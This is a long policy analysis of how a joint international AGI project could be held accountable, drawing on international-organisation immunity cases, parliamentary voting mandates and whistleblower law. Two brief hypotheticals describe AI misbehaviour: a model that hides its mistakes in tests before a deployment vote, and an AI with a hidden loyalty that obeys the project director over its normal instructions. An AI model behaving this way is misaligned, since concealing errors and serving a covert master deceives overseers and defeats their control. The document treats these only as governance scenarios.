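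The result depends heavily on the risk from the national project. If that risk were 40% instead of 20%, perhaps because Congress had stopped supervising the president, the joint project would be better than the national one until the autocracy's chance reached about 46%, and the national project would never be the best of the three. The result depends just as much on the assumption that the joint project would be slower. If the partners' chips and researchers made up for the delay from extra bureaucracy, the joint project would be safer than the national one however strong the autocracy was.

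The 35% is the hardest number to defend because it depends on the autocracy giving up any secret project of its own, which inspectors would have to verify. China's delegate would also answer only to the Party leadership, so if China abused its position in the project, the other members would have to stop it without help from any Chinese court or legislature.

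## To whom an international body answers

Unlike China's delegate, a democracy's delegate to a joint AGI project would answer to an elected government, but several steps would still separate that government's voters from the engineers running the project.

Suppose a Dutch nurse objects to the project's plan to license its AI to foreign police forces. When she votes in a national election, she also has to consider hospitals, housing and taxes. The party she chooses may end up in opposition, or drop the issue to join a coalition. A government that agrees with her may still give up its objection in exchange for something else, perhaps better terms for the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. If it keeps its objection, the Dutch board member may still be outvoted. Even if the board rejects the plan, it depends on the project's staff to comply and to report honestly whether they have.

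Information can also get lost on its way back to parliament. The staff choose what to tell the board, the board member chooses what to tell her minister, and secrecy rules may stop the minister from telling parliament. A national project has a shorter chain, because the government directs the staff itself and no foreign government can outvote it. Some existing international bodies have an even weaker link to voters. At the World Bank, for example, most of the 189 member countries share a board member with others, and one board member represents more than 20 countries.

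### Seven kinds of accountability

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) explains why people disagree about whether international bodies are accountable. Under its delegation model, an organisation should answer to whoever gave it power. Under its participation model, the organisation should answer to the people its decisions affect. World Bank officials consider the Bank accountable because it answers to the governments that created it, while its critics want it to answer to the poor people who live with its projects. Elections in a democracy satisfy both models, since voters choose the government and also live under its laws, but there are no global elections.

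Grant and Keohane identify seven mechanisms that operate in world politics anyway. The last column of the table gives estimates of how each would apply to an AGI body.

| Mechanism | Who can impose a cost | Would an AGI body have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors, who can demote or dismiss staff | Yes for people, but AI workers have no careers to lose |
| Supervisory | Member states, through the board | Yes |
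| Fiscal | Governments that provide the money | Yes at first, less once the AI earns money |
| Legal | Courts | Only if the treaty leaves some court with authority over it |
| Market | Investors and customers | Weakly, if customers have no other supplier |
| Peer | Similar organisations, which can refuse to cooperate | Hardly, since a single project would have no equals |
| Public reputational | The public and other organisations | Only for what the project cannot keep secret |

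Grant and Keohane conclude that multilateral organisations are in many respects more accountable than powerful states, mainly because member governments supervise and fund them. This may not hold for AGI. A body that sold the most capable AI in the world might soon fund itself, and Grant and Keohane observe that self-financing autocracies such as North Korea are very hard to hold to account. Market and peer accountability would also shrink if members stopped training frontier models outside the project, as Forethought proposes. The project would then answer mostly to member governments, and to courts only as far as the treaty allowed.

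Grant and Keohane, like Bovens, separate accountability from checks that apply before a decision, such as Forethought's two-thirds rule. These checks are better suited to irreversible decisions, such as releasing model weights, but they do nothing for people the project has already harmed.

### Cholera in Haiti

Those people might want to sue, but international organisations usually have immunity. This is for a good reason: it stops one country's judges from controlling a body that belongs to many. Without it, an American judge might order an AGI project to disclose its partners' secrets.

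Immunity can also leave victims without compensation. In October 2010, cholera broke out in Haiti near a UN base housing Nepali peacekeepers. Sewage from the base had contaminated a tributary of the Artibonite, the country's largest river, where many people washed and drew their drinking water. About 820,000 people fell ill and nearly 10,000 died.

The UN had agreed with Haiti to set up a commission to hear claims against the peacekeeping force, but it never did. In November 2011 lawyers filed claims with the UN on behalf of 5,000 victims. After 15 months the UN refused to consider them, because they would involve reviewing "political and policy matters". Victims then sued in New York. The US government, which hosts the UN's headquarters, urged the judge to dismiss the case, and he did so in January 2015. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2016. A 1946 convention requires the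 UN to provide some other way of settling private claims, but the judges held that the UN kept its immunity even if it had not done so.

Public criticism achieved more than the lawsuit. Philip Alston, a law professor the UN had appointed to report on extreme poverty, called the UN's position "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". In December 2016 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised to the Haitian people and proposed a two-year programme worth $400 million. But the programme relied mostly on voluntary contributions, and few governments gave much. In April 2020 a group of UN human rights experts complained that the UN had raised about 5% of the money and spent $3.2 million, about $4 for each person who had fallen ill.

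A note in the American Journal of International Law on a later case, *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), uses the epidemic to show that immunity can give organisations too little reason to regulate themselves. The member governments could easily have paid the full $400 million, but they also had too little reason to act, because none stood to lose much by refusing.

### Jam and the power plant in Gujarat

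The International Finance Corporation (IFC) is the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies. In 2008 it lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant near Mundra, in the Indian state of Gujarat, on condition that the company met environmental standards. In 2011 local fishing communities complained to the IFC's internal watchdog, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO). *India*, the CAO's record of the case, reports that a 2013 audit confirmed key parts of the complaint, including that the IFC had not properly considered the risks to vulnerable communities and had left gaps in its supervision of the plant.

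The International Finance Corporation (IFC) has immunity in India, so fishermen and farmers, including Budha Ismail Jam, sued it in Washington in 2015. The IFC claimed absolute immunity there too. In February 2019 the Supreme Court rejected that claim by seven votes to one, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corp*. The Court held that a 1945 law gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments have today, and people can sue foreign governments over some commercial activities. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, partly because Congress had passed the law to encourage organisations to base themselves in the United States.

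Jam's group still lost. The exception for commercial activities applies only if the lawsuit is "based upon" something done in the United States or directly affecting it. The appeals court in Washington ruled in July 2021, in *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2021), that the core of this lawsuit was how the plant operated in India. It relied on the case of a traveller who bought a rail pass in the United States and was injured in an accident involving an Austrian train. Her case was about events in Austria because there was nothing wrong with the sale of the pass. Jam's lawyers objected that the IFC had made its own mistakes in Washington, where it approved and supervised the loan. *Budha Ismail Jam, et al v. IFC*, an account by EarthRights International, which represented the group, says the Supreme Court declined in April 2022 to hear the case a second time.

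The same reasoning could protect an AGI body. If a project in Virginia licensed a model to a foreign police force, and the police used it to arrest the wrong man, an American court might decide that his lawsuit was about the arrest, not the licence. The treaty could also restore full immunity, as the International Monetary Fund's charter does, and governments worried about their secrets would probably want that.

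The CAO's internal process did not give the communities much either. The CAO's *Third Monitoring Report* (2025) was nearly ready in early 2019, but the watchdog held it back because of the lawsuit and published it only in September 2025. The IFC took no further action after the company repaid its loan in 2018. The Indian government, which was supposed to represent the fishermen in the IFC, did not give the watchdog permission to visit in 2017 or 2018.

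Investigators finally visited the site in March 2025. They thought that most of the problems came from the combined effects of the area's many industrial plants, but that the IFC-financed plant had probably caused some of them, including coastal erosion near its outfall and skin rashes among people exposed to its discharged water. The watchdog closed the case on 2 October 2025, acknowledging that the complainants' concerns remained unresolved.

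The company upgraded its coal conveyor, installed sprinklers to keep down dust and drew up a plan to help 24 traditional fishers. But the communities received no compensation, according to Bretton Woods Project's *CAO closure of Tata Mundra case sends chilling message to project-affected communities* (2025). They did win a legal precedent that may help others. The IFC published a new policy on remedies in 2023, though the Centre for Financial Accountability, an Indian group allied with the fishermen, reports wide criticism that the policy offers communities like theirs no real remedy.

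### Kadi and the Security Council

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, did better in court because European governments had to carry out the decision against him. In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put him on its list of suspected supporters of al-Qaeda without giving him a hearing. The European Union then passed a regulation freezing his assets. In 2005 a lower EU court held that it could not annul the regulation without indirectly reviewing the Security Council's decision, which it had almost no power to do. The EU's highest court disagreed in September 2008. It said it was judging only a European law, which had to respect Kadi's rights even if it carried out a Security Council decision.

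Officials responded by sending Kadi a short summary of the allegations and keeping his assets frozen. In July 2013 the court ruled for him again, because the allegations were too vague or lacked supporting evidence. The Security Council had already taken him off the list in October 2012, after a review by the ombudsperson, whose office his first victory had helped to create. Under rules in place since 2011, anyone the ombudsperson recommends removing comes off the list unless all 15 committee members object within 60 days or one of them takes the matter to the full Council.

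Courts in a member country could use the same approach with an AGI body. If the body told Germany to cut off a scientist's access to AI, German judges could examine Germany's order without claiming authority over the body. But this works only when the body needs a member's help, and it could probably cut off the scientist's access itself from its own data centre. The European rulings also had no force elsewhere. Kadi lost a lawsuit in Washington in 2012 over a separate American freeze, which lasted until 2014.

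### The World Bank's Inspection Panel

An organisation can also investigate itself. The World Bank set up its Inspection Panel in September 1993, after an independent review found that it had broken its own rules on resettlement when financing the Sardar Sarovar dam in India. American legislators helped bring this about by threatening to withhold money. Two or more people who believe a Bank project has harmed them can complain to the panel, which examines whether the Bank followed its policies. The panel's three members each serve a single five-year term and can never work for the Bank afterwards, so they have little reason to please its managers.

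In its first 25 years, the panel received roughly 130 complaints and investigated about a quarter of them. Some investigations made a large difference. In 1995 the Bank withdrew from the Arun III dam in Nepal after the panel's first case. In Cambodia, the panel found that the Bank had failed to protect people living around Boeung Kak lake in Phnom Penh from eviction. The Bank stopped making new loans to the country, and in August 2011 the government granted land to the several hundred families who remained, though more than 3,000 families had already left.

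The panel cannot award compensation or stop a project. The Bank's managers propose a remedy and its board decides whether to accept it, so the outcome depends largely on whether the Bank still has influence over the borrower. Cambodia wanted new loans, whereas the company at Mundra had repaid its loan and no longer needed the IFC. An AGI body might keep its influence longer because customers would want each new model. However, its panel would need access to secret records, and people could complain only if they knew the AI had affected them.

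### Rival governments as overseers

Haitian cholera victims and Indian fishermen had little power over the organisations that harmed them, but member governments have far more. The United States spends more than $100 billion a year on intelligence, and even a small member can hire its own experts, withhold its contribution or leave. If one government secretly tried to take control of an AGI project, its partners would have the means to find out and a strong reason to object. No citizen of a country running a national project has comparable resources.

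The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the best available test of this argument. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates accountability in the IAEA's inspection system as strong. That rating mostly concerns how well states answer to the inspectors, not how well the agency answers to anyone. It is still relevant because members of a joint AGI project would also need to answer to one another.

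Governments have often given IAEA inspectors valuable information. In 1992 North Korea declared a very small amount of plutonium, but the inspectors' samples suggested it had made more. The United States then showed the agency's board satellite photographs of two suspected waste sites, and in February 1993 the board demanded access to them. North Korea refused. Any country can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 90 days' notice, and North Korea did so in 2003, then tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had detected the violation 13 years earlier but could not agree on a punishment severe enough to stop the programme.

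Governments can also supply false information. Before the Iraq war, the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Inspectors quickly discovered that the documents were forged. A false accusation about AI might be harder to expose. Rost points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium, while AI tests can show that a system has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Partners in a joint project would at least work in the same laboratory, so they would have much better access than visiting inspectors.

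Rivalry among its members can deadlock an international body. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of a panel of experts that had monitored UN sanctions on North Korea since 2009. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members voted to keep the panel, but it closed the next month. By then Russia was receiving North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was designed so that a veto in the UN Security Council could not protect Iran from sanctions. If one of the governments in the agreement complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, two months after the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations. The sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AGI treaty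 could similarly make permission for large training runs lapse after a complaint unless members voted to continue. One member could then stop the work for selfish reasons, so the treaty might require complaints from two or three governments.

### Whom rivalry protects

Rival governments may watch an organisation closely and still ignore harm to people who are not their concern. From 1996 to 2003 the UN let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine. A committee of Security Council members could block Iraq's purchases, and the United States and Britain held up many that might have had military uses. Saddam Hussein's government paid suppliers inflated prices and took part of the money back. UN staff warned the committee about suspicious prices in about 70 contracts, but no member blocked a contract for that reason. An independent inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the Federal Reserve,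 reported in 2005 that Iraq had collected about $1.8 billion in illegal payments under the programme, from more than 2,200 companies.

The committee's members also knew that Iraq was smuggling oil to Jordan and Turkey, and mostly tolerated it because both countries were useful allies that depended on the trade. The members disagreed bitterly about Iraq, and their rivalry made them alert to weapons but did not lead them to protect the Iraqi public's money.

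In a joint AGI project, rivalry between members would therefore do more to prevent one state from dominating another than to prevent the mistreatment of individuals. Japan would have little reason to object if the project's AI helped Canada to spy on Canadian protesters, or if an experiment harmed people in a country outside the project. Members might even keep quiet about each other's conduct in return for silence about their own.

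Allied intelligence agencies have already cooperated in ways their citizens could not scrutinise. In February 2015 a British tribunal ruled that Britain's rules for obtaining communications intercepted by the US National Security Agency had been unlawful until December 2014, because the government had kept the rules secret. Both governments accepted the arrangement, so neither had a reason to expose it.

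Grant and Keohane warn that officials from several governments who work together informally are likely to collude against outsiders unless their interests differ. The interests of the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal might not differ enough, since five of them already share intelligence. Adding China would make the group more diverse and protect China against American domination, but a Chinese delegate would be unlikely to complain about the surveillance of citizens.

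A national project would not necessarily treat foreigners better than an international one would. Grant and Keohane note that even democratic states are biased against noncitizens. Citizens of the member states have more to lose from an international project, because its immunity could deprive them of legal rights they would have against their own government.

A treaty could give both groups somewhere to complain. The UN never set up the claims commission it had promised in Haiti. To avoid repeating that failure, an AGI treaty could forbid the project to begin training until a tribunal was ready to hear cases. People from any country could file claims, and members would pay into a compensation fund in advance so that victims would not have to wait for voluntary donations. Governments would probably insist on capping their liability, and a serious accident could easily cost more than the cap.

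## Whether national parliaments can control votes in an international body

Without waiting for a tribunal to hear complaints about a joint AGI project, a parliament can try to control how its own government votes on the project's board. Its three options are to refuse to approve the treaty, refuse to pay, or tell the government's representative how to vote.

A parliament has the most power when it approves the treaty, because it can attach conditions to its consent, but it can do this only once unless member states later amend the treaty. It can use its control over funding each time the project needs more money. It can influence a single decision, such as whether to release a particular model, only through voting instructions.

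### Denmark's negotiating mandates

Ministers from European Union (EU) member states vote on EU laws in the Council. Denmark's parliament, the Folketing, has given its ministers mandates for these votes since 1973 and was the first in Europe to do so, according to the Danish Parliament's *The European Affairs Committee*. Before the Council decides a matter of major significance, a Danish minister must present a negotiating position to the European Affairs Committee.

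The committee does not hold a formal vote. Under the rules that Folketinget compiled in October 2024, its members receive a written briefing eight days before the meeting. After the discussion, the chair counts how many seats the parties that clearly objected hold in the whole parliament. The position fails if the total is 90 or more of 179. A party that stays silent or doesn't attend does not count as objecting, so the minister needs only to avoid a majority against the position.

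The minister also says how much each point matters to the government. If the minister attaches "decisive weight" to a condition, Denmark will vote against the proposal unless the other governments accept that condition. The minister may need a new mandate if the proposal changes fundamentally during the negotiations.

These mandates do not legally bind the government. Ministers follow them because parliament can remove the government, and Denmark typically has minority governments. A British government with a large majority would usually get whatever mandate it asked for.

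The Danish system also has gaps that would matter for AGI. The government decides which issues are significant enough to need a mandate. On the EU's foreign and security policy, it only has to inform the committee, and a government could argue that most decisions about AGI fall under that policy. According to Folketinget's summary, a reform group appointed by the committee concluded in 2021 that parliament became involved in EU business too little and too late. Similarly, by the time an AGI board voted on a model, engineers might have spent months designing it for a use that parliament would have rejected.

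### Germany's automatic "no"

Germany has stricter rules for the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), a fund that lends to euro countries in financial trouble. Many of them come from court rulings. In September 2011, the Federal Constitutional Court held that elected members of the Bundestag, the lower house, must keep control of fundamental budget decisions even when governments act jointly, and could not give that control away through vague authorisations.

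In June 2012 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government had not properly informed the Bundestag while negotiating the European Stability Mechanism treaty. That September the court refused to stop Germany from joining, but set two conditions. Germany's liability could not rise above €190 billion without the consent of Germany's representative, and the treaty's secrecy rules could not prevent either house of parliament from being fully informed. The other members accepted both conditions in a joint declaration.

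The German law that puts the ESM into effect, the *ESM-Finanzierungsgesetz* (2012), lets the German representative vote for a decision that affects the Bundestag's overall responsibility for the budget, or abstain, only after the full Bundestag has approved it. Without that approval, he must vote no. He must also take part in the vote, because the ESM makes its main decisions by unanimity among those voting, and a proposal could pass if he stayed away.

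According to the Bundestag research service, less important decisions need only the consent of the Bundestag's Budget Committee, but the full chamber can take any of them back from the committee at any time.

This procedure can be fast. On 13 April 2013 the finance ministry asked the Bundestag to approve a rescue for Cyprus, and members voted five days later. But the members already knew the subject well, and a new AI might be much harder to understand.

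Germany's "no" is powerful in the European Stability Mechanism (ESM) partly because Germany has more than a quarter of the votes, enough to block even an emergency decision, which needs 85%. In Forethought's design for an AGI project, Germany might have only about 2% of the votes. Even if major decisions needed the founders' agreement, Germany would need three other founders to help it block one.

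A parliament's control over money may weaken after its country joins an international body. In its final ruling on the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the Federal Constitutional Court (2014) found that the Bundestag still had enough control of the budget, but required Germany to be ready to pay any capital the fund called for, in full and on time. An ESM member that misses such a payment loses its vote. If an AGI treaty had the same rule, a parliament that withheld money in protest would also give up its country's vote.

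### Congress and the World Bank

The US Congress uses ordinary laws to instruct American representatives at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Since 1977 these representatives have had to oppose loans to governments that commit gross human rights abuses, unless the money would meet basic needs. A 1989 law forbids them to vote for a project with significant environmental effects unless the board has had an assessment of those effects for at least 120 days. In January 2014 Congress used a spending bill to require them to press for remedies for people harmed by the banks' projects, according to Bretton Woods Project's *US congressional legislation threatens IMF and World Bank plans* (2014).

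In *Congress Underestimated* (2013), the law professor Kristina Daugirdas studied whether a legislature's voting instructions work, using about forty years of American participation in the World Bank. She found that Congress persistently, and often successfully, tried to influence the Bank, mainly by threatening to cut its funding. This is evidence against the common view that international organisations weaken national legislatures.

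One contributor to Opinio Juris' *AJIL Symposium* (2013), an online discussion of her article, had previously argued that presidents might favour international bodies to weaken legislative oversight. He accepted that her research showed what Congress could do. In the same discussion, Abebe (2013) suggested that a president might embrace Congress's preferences without acting on them.

Presidents also dispute that Congress may instruct them at all. In June 2009 Barack Obama signed a law that gave the IMF more money, but said he would not treat the law's instructions about negotiating positions as limits on his authority. In July the House voted 429 to 2 for an amendment meant to make him follow those instructions.

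Daugirdas's evidence applies only partly to AGI. The World Bank regularly needs new money for its poorest borrowers, whereas an AGI project might soon pay for itself. According to Opinio Juris, she also thinks people exaggerate the president's dominance of foreign affairs, especially "outside the context of wars and crises". A race to build AGI would probably feel like a crisis, so her argument may be weaker there.

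A later study, *Do Domestic Politics Shape US Influence in the World Bank*, examines how a president might get around Congress. An administration on bad terms with Congress finds it harder to use US foreign aid as a diplomatic tool, so the study's hypothesis is that such an administration will put more pressure on international organisations to send money where it wants. A president whom Congress had denied a domestic AI programme might similarly try to pursue the work through an international project.

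### The IMF reform that waited five years

In December 2010 the IMF's members agreed to double its permanent resources and give emerging economies more votes, which would make China the third-largest shareholder. The change needed the consent of members with 85% of the votes. The United States had almost 17%, and a 1945 law prevents its government from agreeing to such a change without Congress.

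Obama supported the reform, which the members had hoped to complete by October 2012, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015. Congress also required the United States to seek the repeal of a rule that had let the IMF lend to Greece in 2010 despite doubts that Greece could repay its debts. The IMF dropped the rule the following month.

A legislature can therefore delay a change that its own president and most other governments want. But Congress was delaying a reform to give other countries more influence. If partners in an AGI project wanted to reduce America's 52% of the votes, Congress might be a greater obstacle than the president.

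### A vote on deploying a new AI

Suppose an AGI project's staff ask the board to let tax offices and hospitals use a new model. In a few of several thousand tests, the model hid its mistakes. The staff think they have fixed the problem, and the board will vote in three weeks. Forethought lists deployment as a major decision.

Legislators would first need to see the test results. A minister briefing them might mention the repair without saying how few tests the staff had run since. *Six Ways to Better Involve National Parliaments in EU Affairs* (Fasone, Lupo and Rozenberg, 2026) reports that the Bundestag had seven staff in Brussels in June 2025, which reduces its dependence on ministers for information. A parliament could similarly post its own specialists with security clearance at the AGI project to read the original test reports.

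A national law could also adapt Congress's 120-day rule by forbidding the country's representative from voting for a deployment unless the board and these specialists had received the test results at least 14 days earlier. The project's staff would then have a reason to supply the results promptly.

A mandate need not take long. The Danish committee gets its papers eight days ahead, and the Bundestag decided on Cyprus in five days. Even at METR's fastest estimate, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by only about 6% in eight days. The delay could still be harmful if the new model were needed to stop a cyberattack already under way.

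Publishing a mandate might weaken the negotiator. If the Dutch parliament wanted to delay deployment by three months but would accept one month, the other governments would offer one month as soon as they found out. Publishing a firm condition can strengthen the negotiator, because negotiators can gain from being visibly unable to give way, as the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A parliament might therefore publish the conditions it will not drop and keep its fallback position private. This would backfire if several parliaments published conditions that could not all be met.

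The test results might also contain secrets, such as the wording that makes the model reveal how to break into a hospital's computers. Denmark's ordinary rule for closed meetings would be unsuitable because it protects the opinions that members and ministers express but lets members pass on factual information, which may be the dangerous part with an AI model. Danish ministers can ask for stricter secrecy, and a member who breaks it may be committing a crime.

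### Confidential and urgent votes

Parliaments have found different ways to handle business that they can't discuss publicly or that can't wait.

| Parliament | Who decides in private | What others may learn | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | The European Affairs Committee | Members may tell their party colleagues, unless stricter secrecy applies | When the committee and the government agree that important negotiating interests require it |
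| Finland | The Grand Committee, with 25 of the 200 members of parliament | The agenda and documents, but not what anyone said | Most EU business |
| Germany | Nine members of the Budget Committee | The whole Bundestag, once the need for secrecy has passed | Only when a euro rescue fund buys government bonds from investors |

Finland's mandates are politically binding, and ministers must explain any departure to the committee in detail. Fasone and colleagues think the committee's private meetings have helped the parties compromise and made scrutiny more effective, although they keep citizens from following the debate.

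The German panel was originally meant to do much more. A 2011 law let nine members act for the whole Bundestag on urgent or confidential decisions of the ESM's predecessor. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, the law normally treated emergency measures to stop a crisis from spreading as urgent or confidential, and it let the government claim that other measures were too. The Bundestag elected the panel on 26 October 2011, and the court suspended it the next day after two members of parliament complained.

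In February 2012 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that parliament could let a panel decide without the other members only to protect another interest of constitutional rank, and only as far as strictly necessary. According to a note by the Bundestag, this left the panel with only decisions on bond purchases. Those decisions needed secrecy because investors who heard about a planned purchase could act first and defeat its purpose.

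An AGI treaty could apply the same test. If spies were copying a model, a public debate about shutting down the computers would warn them, so a small panel could reasonably make that decision. A deployment would seldom qualify, because a week of debate would not usually defeat its purpose. Governments would be tempted to call every deployment urgent on the grounds that a rival was catching up, just as the 2011 law treated most crisis measures as urgent.

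Germany's rule that its representative must vote "no" unless parliament has approved a "yes" also needs adjusting for AI, because voting "no" is not always the safe choice. Representatives could be allowed to vote for pausing a model or repairing a security flaw without parliament's approval, provided the treaty defined repairs narrowly enough to exclude giving the model new abilities.

### Whether nine parliaments would paralyse the project

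One parliament can hold up the rest, as the euro countries found in 2011. In July their leaders agreed to expand the ESM's predecessor, a change that needed approval in all 17 countries. Slovakia's parliament rejected the plan on 11 October, bringing down the government. Parliament approved it two days later, after the opposition obtained early elections in return for its support. The process took 12 weeks. A parliament with a veto over an AGI project could likewise demand concessions unrelated to the project.

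An AGI project would be much less vulnerable if it did not need every parliament's consent. Suppose, for illustration, that each of nine parliaments independently approves 90% of the proposals put to it. If each had a veto, only 39% of proposals would pass. If approval from any six were enough, 99% would pass. But no proposal could get two-thirds of the votes without the United States, so Congress would still have a veto if it controlled the American vote. That would lower the share of proposals that pass to about 90%, assuming that later members supply any other votes needed. A political movement that spread across several countries could lower it further.

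Parliaments could also require a separate mandate only for major decisions. The Danish government can use a "standard mandate", a written framework for how it will vote on a group of related technical matters, and must report each year on how it voted. A parliament could let its representative approve routine updates to a model that had passed agreed tests and had no new uses. To stop a government from passing off a major change as routine, the full parliament could keep the right to take back any decision, as the Bundestag can from its Budget Committee.

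Limiting mandates in this way would leave a gap in Forethought's design. The United States could pass ordinary decisions alone, so instructions from the other eight parliaments would not affect those decisions. Only Congress could change the result, and it would have to direct a president who might deny its power to do so.

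## Whether insiders and the press can expose abuse

A parliament can order its delegate to vote against a dangerous model only if it learns that the model is dangerous. Suppose a safety tester finds that a project's newest AI has a hidden loyalty. In a few unusual tests, it ignores its normal instructions and obeys the project's director. The tester's supervisor tells her to leave the result out of her report.

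Her next options depend on who employs her. The table compares an American intelligence employee who has a security clearance with a UN staff member. The UN's rules are the closest model for an international AGI body, although a treaty could set better or worse ones.

| Question | American intelligence employee | UN staff member |
|---|---|---|
| Whom may she tell? | Her superiors, inspectors general and, by a set procedure, the congressional intelligence committees | Her head of department or internal investigators; outsiders only if the internal route is unsafe or has failed |
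| What protects her job? | A ban on reprisals, which the executive enforces | A ban on reprisals, on which an Ethics Office makes recommendations |
| Can she go to court? | Not over the loss of her clearance | Only to the UN's own tribunals |
| Could she go to prison? | Yes, if she gives classified information to a reporter | The UN can only discipline her, but a national government might prosecute |

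### The American route to Congress

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets intelligence employees and contractors report an "urgent concern" to Congress. This can be a serious abuse or breach of the law in an intelligence activity, or a false statement to Congress. DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, describes the steps:

1. The tester complains to her agency's inspector general, who has 14 days to send a credible complaint to the head of the agency.
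2. The head of the agency has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. If he thinks he has a conflict of interest, he returns it, and the inspector general sends it to a more senior official instead.
3. If the inspector general rejects or misreports the complaint, she may go to the committees herself. She must first tell the head of the agency and follow his instructions on protecting secrets.

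The committees could therefore learn of the hidden loyalty within three weeks. In August 2019 an intelligence employee used this procedure to report that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president in a phone call to investigate Joe Biden. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. But the acting director of national intelligence did not forward it to the committees after consulting the White House, which said executive privilege covered much of it. Justice Department lawyers argued that the law did not apply, because the president is not a member of the intelligence community and his call was not an intelligence activity.

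Atkinson told the committees that he had a complaint he could not send them. Congress received it on 25 September, after the White House had released a record of the call. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him. The complainant faced no charges, but Trump's allies circulated a name they said was the complainant's, and Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April. According to DeVine, the confidentiality rules bind only the inspector general, so they do not stop a legislator or journalist from identifying a whistleblower. In its *Fact Sheet Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls on Congress to ban such exposure and let its victims sue.

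Congress has since closed part of the gap. Inspectors general alone now decide what counts as an urgent concern, and a complaint to the intelligence community's inspector general no longer has to involve something the director of national intelligence oversees. These changes would help the tester if the AI were loyal to the president. But she might still have to show that building an AI is an intelligence activity, which would be harder if a civilian research department ran the project.

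The procedure can also stall. In May 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence. It alleged that officials had restricted a highly classified report for political reasons and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime. The employee decided to take the complaint directly to Congress, which required security instructions from Gabbard's office. The inspector general's office asked for them at least monthly, according to *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026). A few congressional leaders finally read the complaint in early February 2026, around the time the *Wall Street Journal* revealed its existence.

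AP's *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* (2026) reports that Gabbard's office denied delaying the complaint and said the classified details had made the review harder. The complaint may have had little merit. CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress* (2026) quotes the new inspector general's view that it probably was not an urgent concern, and the Republican chairman of the House committee called it not credible. But a well-founded complaint would have gone through the same office, and the 14-day and seven-day limits did not prevent a delay of more than eight months.

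### Reprisals and security clearances

Despite its name, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 does not forbid reprisals. President Barack Obama banned them in October 2012 in Presidential Policy Directive 19. Congress wrote the ban into law in 2014 and extended it to contractors in 2018. An agency may not dismiss or demote an employee, or revoke her clearance, for making a lawful report.

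The ban is hard to enforce. The tester could appeal within her agency and then ask for a panel of inspectors general, which has 180 days to review her claim. The head of her agency must consider the panel's recommendations but may reject them. Congress left enforcement of the ban to the president, who might not want to protect someone who had accused him or his project director.

The law also rules out judicial review and private lawsuits over the loss of a clearance. The tester could not enter the laboratory without one, so an agency could end her career there by revoking it. Courts have extended *Egan*, the 1988 ruling on the Navy's refusal of a clearance, to other claims of retaliation. In April 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a former Department of Homeland Security employee's claim that the department had stalled his clearance because he had complained of disability discrimination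 (Bloomberg Law, *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied*, 2026). The judges said that *Egan* requires them to defer to the executive on clearances, according to HCAMag's *Court blocks federal employee's retaliation claim over stalled security clearance*.

Another appeals court applied *Egan* to an employee of a private contractor who said the company had retaliated against him. Jenner & Block's *Fifth Circuit Panel Holds It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction* quotes the dissenting judge's warning that this would "essentially immunize government contractors" in cases about lost clearances. He noted that contractors employ more than 2.9 million people with access to classified information. If AI companies built a national project under contract, much of its staff might be in the same position as that employee.

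### Thomas Drake and the Espionage Act

Thomas Drake, a senior executive at the National Security Agency, first used official channels to object to an expensive surveillance programme called Trailblazer. He thought that it was wasteful and that the agency had passed over a cheaper system with better privacy safeguards. He told his superiors, spoke to congressional staff and helped with an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general. Still dissatisfied, he began giving information to a reporter at the *Baltimore Sun* in 2006.

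FBI agents searched Drake's home in November 2007. In April 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, five of them under the Espionage Act for keeping classified documents, and he faced up to 35 years in prison. He maintained that he had given the reporter nothing classified. In June 2011, days before his trial, prosecutors dropped all ten charges, and he pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour of exceeding authorised use of a computer. He received a year's probation, but the case had already ended his career.

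The Ukraine whistleblower followed the official procedure and had an inspector general willing to tell Congress about the obstruction. Drake's internal complaints had no comparable effect, and once he went to the press, none of the whistleblower laws protected him.

Under the Espionage Act of 1917, giving national defence information to anyone not entitled to receive it carries up to ten years in prison for each offence. The act has no public-interest defence, so a jury is not supposed to acquit the tester on the grounds that she exposed a plot. At the 1973 trial of Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War, his lawyer asked why he had copied the documents, and the judge did not let him answer.

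### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Like other unfinished bills, it will lapse when the new Congress begins.

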